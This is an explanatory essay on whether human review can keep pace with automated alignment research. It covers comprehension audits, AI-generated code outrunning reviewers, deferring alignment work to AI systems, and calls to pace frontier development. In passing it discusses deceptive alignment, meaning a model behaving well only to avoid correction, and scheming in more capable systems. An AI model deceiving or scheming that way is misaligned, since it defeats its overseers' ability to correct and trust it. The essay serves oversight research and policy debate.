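Even experts need time to learn an unfamiliar system. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) suggest that when the person who understood an important system leaves, colleagues who keep building on it should have about two months to show that they understand it. An agent that finishes a search every 60 hours could finish about 24 searches in that time.

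AI explanations might help people learn faster, but they might also leave them understanding less. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. AI help impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. Reviewing research is a different task, so these results don't show that AI explanations fail there, but they are a reason to test the explanations before relying on them.

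Some delays come from how long experiments take, not how fast people learn. If a reviewer asks whether a method still works after a month of further training, adding ten reviewers won't produce the answer sooner.

### What happened when code outran its reviewers

Software companies already have AI systems that write code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

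The company took ten months to reach its target. By then, the total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as much to handle, and review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
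| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company kept its pace by accepting less human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. They warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about using AI.

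The result is less reassuring for alignment data than for ordinary code. A programmer who finds a bad change can usually reverse it, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in a trained model may be impossible to detect, and that removing it requires retraining the model.

Their own analysis of open-source AI projects at 224 organisations suggests that reviewers there are also giving each line of code less attention. By June 2026, on changes that showed signs of AI use, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, and on other changes 46% as many. Over roughly the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. The two results use different averages, so they can't be combined exactly, but people seem to be writing about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code.

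Some developers see this as progress. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who think human review stops companies from benefiting fully from AI and people who want humans to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

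### Keeping pace by designing the tests

If people mainly design the tests, as the April study expects, review might not slow anything down. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that people have to select benchmarks separately for each model, since tasks get easier for more capable ones. The 17 hours in the calculation would therefore recur with every model. Those hours cover only checking existing tests, and inventing a good one can take far longer.

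Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that this is where most alignment research gets stuck. He divides the research into four kinds of work: carrying out a well-specified experiment, exploring an open technical question, turning a vague concern into a precise question, and deciding which directions matter. In March 2026, he expected AI to automate most of the work of carrying out well-specified experiments within a year. He expected it to help people turn vague concerns into precise questions perhaps twice as fast, with no larger speedup within 18 months.

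His example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it wants to avoid correction. Before anyone can test for it, someone has to define it precisely enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which captures the original worry.

Suppose a project takes six weeks of experiments and four weeks of deciding what to measure. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster and the deciding twice as fast, the project takes 2.6 weeks. People could keep pace with the experiments on questions they had already defined, but about three quarters of the project would be spent deciding what to measure. A developer could avoid that wait only by continuing to optimise for the old tests.

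Africa admits that this could change suddenly. Good judgement might turn out to come from general reasoning ability, or a new way of checking alignment claims might make defining questions ordinary technical work. His 18 months run until September 2027. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results since he wrote show how fast AI has improved at questions that people have already stated precisely, as he expected.

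### Handing the work to AI

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a broad form of deference, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Humans would keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how people should govern the world, and the AI systems would still accept correction from humans.

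Redwood Research expects that AI systems about as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. Running day and night at 30 times human speed, such a system would do about 126 working weeks of thinking while a person spent one 40-hour week reading its last dataset. A developer that required this reading would fall far behind one that did not.

The essay recommends handing the work over to AI systems soon after they become capable enough to do it, and no later than necessary, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. The hope is that systems that start out sufficiently trustworthy and wise will make their successors more so. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but not that it is easy to reach.

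Staying in the basin would also take time. The essay measures the extra research needed to keep systems trustworthy as a share of the research needed to make them more capable. If the next level of capability takes six weeks of work and keeping the systems trustworthy takes another three, the share is 50%, and a rival that skips the extra work gains three weeks. Redwood Research thinks the real figure could be anywhere from negligible to ten times the capability research. Given a good start, it puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at over 90%, even with a lead of only about a month, though it adds a question mark to that estimate.

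All this assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and other problems that would make tests misleading. Deference still requires human review, but concentrates it on one decision, whether to trust the AI systems. Researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own, and of no agreement about what would be good enough.

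Redwood Research says that deferring in a hurry "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be "highly preferable". In Transformer's article, Greenblatt similarly says that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options."

Deference can also be partial. Humans might let AI systems check the training data but still choose which problems to work on. Reviewing ideas through summaries already means deferring to AI systems on some of the details. Someone who favours this kind of review needs a reason to trust the systems with those details, which is much easier to provide than a reason to trust them with everything.

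### Limits that more capable AI would not remove

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rejects the assumption behind many plans for automated alignment that a shortage of capable researchers holds alignment research back. If that assumption were right, better AI would produce more alignment research at the same time as it created more danger. Some forecasters conclude from it that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

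According to the paper, progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity, and structural barriers would still hold research back even if the AI were intelligent enough. If so, a company that waited until the critical period to build that capacity might have thousands of excellent AARs but too few people and procedures to use their work.

The software company that He and colleagues studied fits this picture in one respect, because it could buy as much AI coding as it wanted but its number of reviewers grew far more slowly than the code. The August alignment study fits it less well, since the agents made progress on all ten failures within days. But people had already prepared the problems and tests for those AARs, and the study doesn't show how quickly an organisation can prepare them for a new problem.

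If the paper is right, slowing AI development would help only if people used the time to build review capacity. A company that paused training for six months but didn't train new reviewers or write better tests would face much the same problem afterwards. Building that capacity early might also shorten a later slowdown.

### Calls to slow down

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote *Automation collapse* and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in 2026 that governments should slow AI development now. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though it might take 10 to 20. Until models surpass people, humans can usually tell whether a model's work is good, and correct it if it isn't. After that, Irving expects models to increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Evidence from today's models may not show what will happen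 then.

He distinguishes short pauses near especially dangerous training runs from longer international slowdowns. Even a pause of a few months would let a company move people and computing power to safety work. The company could also use a training method that is safer but two to ten times slower, which it would probably reject in a race. The extra time could also allow a thorough reading of training data.

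In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies made a more limited request. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), they also wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace deliberately.

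Two months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He doesn't mean that training should stop. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if companies used it to advance alignment.

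His first step is to give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. They would examine training pipelines and processes as well as finished models, so they could review artifacts and ideas before there was a model to test. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to extend the agreement to the rest of the world.

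In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a similar request in a letter calling on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). They want companies to cooperate until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities. Someone would have to judge when that had happened, and the judgment would depend on how well people can assess alignment research.

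National governments have been less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, discussed principles for legislation and what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the meantime. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build powerful AI while trying to set a good example, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race as well.

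### The cost to a careful developer

The usual objection to slowing down is that a developer that slows down alone loses its lead to a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no single company can risk starting one.

Two developers deciding whether to spend an extra month on review can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. If both spend the month, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, it falls a month behind. A developer that cares most about staying ahead will skip the month in either case, and both may end up with less review than they wanted.

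How much this matters depends on the kind of review. Suppose a developer has a 12-week lead and spends one week per model reading the winning datasets, while its rival spends none. If the rest of the work takes both of them 12 weeks per model, the rival would need about three years to catch up. If automation cuts the rest of the work to one week, the rival would catch up in less than six months. The objection is therefore weak against modest review today, but it becomes much stronger as AI takes over more of the development. It is already strong against reading every dataset.

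Agreements between companies could remove the disadvantage if each could check that the others were complying. Amodei thinks embedded evaluators would make such checks possible. He also supports restricting chip exports and better protecting models from theft, so that a slowdown doesn't help China overtake the United States. Irving thinks coordination may be easier than it looks, because agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow development substantially.

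Irving also questions how much a pause would cost the economy. He thinks businesses have barely begun to learn how to use current models, so growth would continue for years even if companies trained no new ones. This addresses the worry about lost benefits better than the worry about lost leads, since a rival could still overtake a company that stopped training.

A lead is also valuable partly because a careful developer can use it for review. A developer that never does so gets little safety from being careful. Redwood Research points out that developers will have to divide their lead between preparing AI systems for humans to defer to and giving those systems time to work afterwards, probably without knowing how much time each needs.

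Governments have sometimes imposed delays. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised similar concerns. These delays show that governments can slow even the leading companies, although they affected the use of finished models and were not meant to give reviewers time.

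### Making development wait for understanding

In his 2023 talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed that AI systems should ask for approval before any consequential action, and that a person should have to understand the reasons for the action before approving it. The AI might have to teach that person the background and even give them a quiz. Schulman predicted heavy pressure to drop such a rule "because it'll slow things down".

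Bodkin and colleagues have worked out a version for AI companies, called a comprehension audit. Independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a new training dataset, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. The meetings might last up to 90 minutes. Those people must explain, without AI help, how the research works and why they made the main decisions. If they fail, the company must pause development of that work and any release that depends on it until they show that they understand it. Repeated failures bring wider restrictions.

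The audits mostly test whether people understand the ideas and how the work was done. People must thoroughly understand the design, implementation and research process and be familiar with the results, but they needn't explain why the model behaves as it does. A team could therefore pass with a dataset that improves honesty for unknown reasons, as long as the team understood how an AAR built and tested it.

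Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If people would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Seventeen 90-minute meetings would take about 26 hours, plus preparation. But sampling saves time mainly for the auditors. Staff wouldn't know which work the auditors would choose, so they would have to understand all of it, and that could slow development much more than the meetings.

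Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on evidence of human understanding. They have not yet tried the scheme they propose, and they suggest that a first trial should not be able to stop work. They think competition could help as well as hurt, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access, although neither has promised to test what its staff understand.

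Developers could also require a safety case before training a more capable model. Redwood Research would ideally like something like this but thinks it is unlikely. Bodkin and colleagues want human oversight to be required until a strong safety case shows that it is unnecessary.

Under such a condition, people would have to finish their review before the training run began. They couldn't test the finished model, so the argument would have to rest on the methods, the training data, and the behaviour of earlier models or trial copies. A week spent reading the winning datasets would delay the model by a week, unless people started reading while the agents were still searching.
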